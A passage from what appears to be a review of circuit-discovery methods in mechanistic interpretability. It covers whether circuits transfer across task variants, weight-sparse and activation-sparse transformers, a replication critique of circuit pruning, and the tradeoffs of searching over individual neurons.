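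Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, for a total of 136 pairs across three models.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
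| Only one of the two circuits works on the other variant | 86 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation among the test prompts, but not for differences between repeated searches, which were large in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

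The two studies together show that edge overlap is a poor indicator of function. The circuits in Rai and colleagues' seven pairs had a median edge overlap of 45% but did not work on each other's prompts. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits from different bands shared only about 37% of their edges, yet they mostly worked on each other's prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits, to avoid mixing mechanisms. Their method computes every edge's attribution score on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. The circuits differ in which prompts they are faithful to, but Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, not as established mechanisms.

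### Models trained to have simple circuits

If ordinary models allow too many explanations, researchers could train models whose circuits are easier to identify. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and set most weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

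For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers learned a mask over very small units, including single neurons and single attention-head channels. They replaced everything outside the mask with its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

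One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested their explanation of a circuit for nested lists on new inputs. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the lists are nested. If the intact model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in similarly capable models with ordinary weights. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a score on the original task, because the prediction concerned the intact model and inputs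 that were not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that any two values an explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable, and that researchers be able to replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes in normal use. Their circuits met the first condition only on some tasks, and in early tests the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. They defend mean ablation as more demanding than patching between paired prompts. For example, if both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

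In February 2026, another researcher repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But the researcher argued that they often differed from what the intact model was doing, for four reasons:

- The search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to say "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It needed about 30 nodes to reach 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".
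- In the intact model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded to little except names.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One responded to men's names in the intact model and to women's names after pruning.
- On a task with two names of opposite gender, many circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of those sentences.

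The last result arose because the search often found a rule that the intact model could not have been relying on. The rule was to choose the pronoun whose gender is the opposite of the second name's. The correct pronoun refers to the first name, but this rule works equally well when the two names always differ in gender.

Pruning also makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes with weak effects can look sufficient. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger but improved their performance on same-gender names in only one of the two models compared.

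The researcher used zero ablation instead of Gao and colleagues' mean ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The criticism therefore applies most directly to a modified version of the method. It concerns the circuit search rather than weight-sparse training, and it does not overturn the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed on the intact model.

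Another researcher replied that ablating everything outside a circuit at once allows important effects to cancel. Suppose one node outside the circuit adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the logit difference unchanged, so both nodes look irrelevant. Ablating random subsets, or subsets chosen to cause the most damage, would reveal their effects. The researcher suspected that recent neuron circuits have this problem too, but had not checked.

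Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted the neurons' activity instead of the weights. Their model, also trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, but only eight neurons per layer can be active on any token. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when the neurons were active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

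After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 left about 20% of it. Some of the neurons responded to words in the prompt, some responded to hunger, and some promoted "eat" directly. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

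These circuits are small partly because there are few active neurons to choose from, at most 40 per token or about 400 over a ten-word prompt. Each circuit explains one prediction on one prompt, so its score doesn't measure whether the same neurons would work on a similar sentence. Korznikov and colleagues present the model as a testbed because its active neurons are known exactly. These neurons provide a reference for the units, but the correct circuit is still unknown.

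Neither approach makes existing large models simpler. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. In two early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction.

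### What smaller units change

Smaller units help when a component does several things at once. If two mechanisms use the same MLP block, a search over blocks must keep the whole block for both, while a search over neurons may separate them. A search over neurons could also test whether rare and common words use different neurons in the same block, a possibility that Makou and colleagues left open.

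There are, however, far more possible circuits of neurons than of MLP blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 MLP blocks, which form about 4 billion different sets, but there are about 10⁷⁵⁷ ways to choose 200 of its neurons. If Chen and colleagues' theory is right, many more of these sets will happen to add up to the right answer. A search that rewards only small size and high accuracy then has more chances to find a circuit like the one for the nonsense task. Matching the whole output distribution, or testing on prompts unlike those used in the search, should rule out many such circuits.

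Connections between neurons are also harder to check because there are many more of them. Neuron studies therefore mostly test which neurons matter, not how they are connected. Weight-sparse models are an exception because most possible connections are missing. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

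The choice of ablation matters equally for units of every size. Zeroing a neuron can remove a constant signal, as in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, and zeroing an edge can remove positional information, as in the Tracr program. A dataset can also mix several mechanisms however small the units are, so a set of neurons selected for its average effect could combine two mechanisms and still score well, as the circuit for addition and entity binding did.
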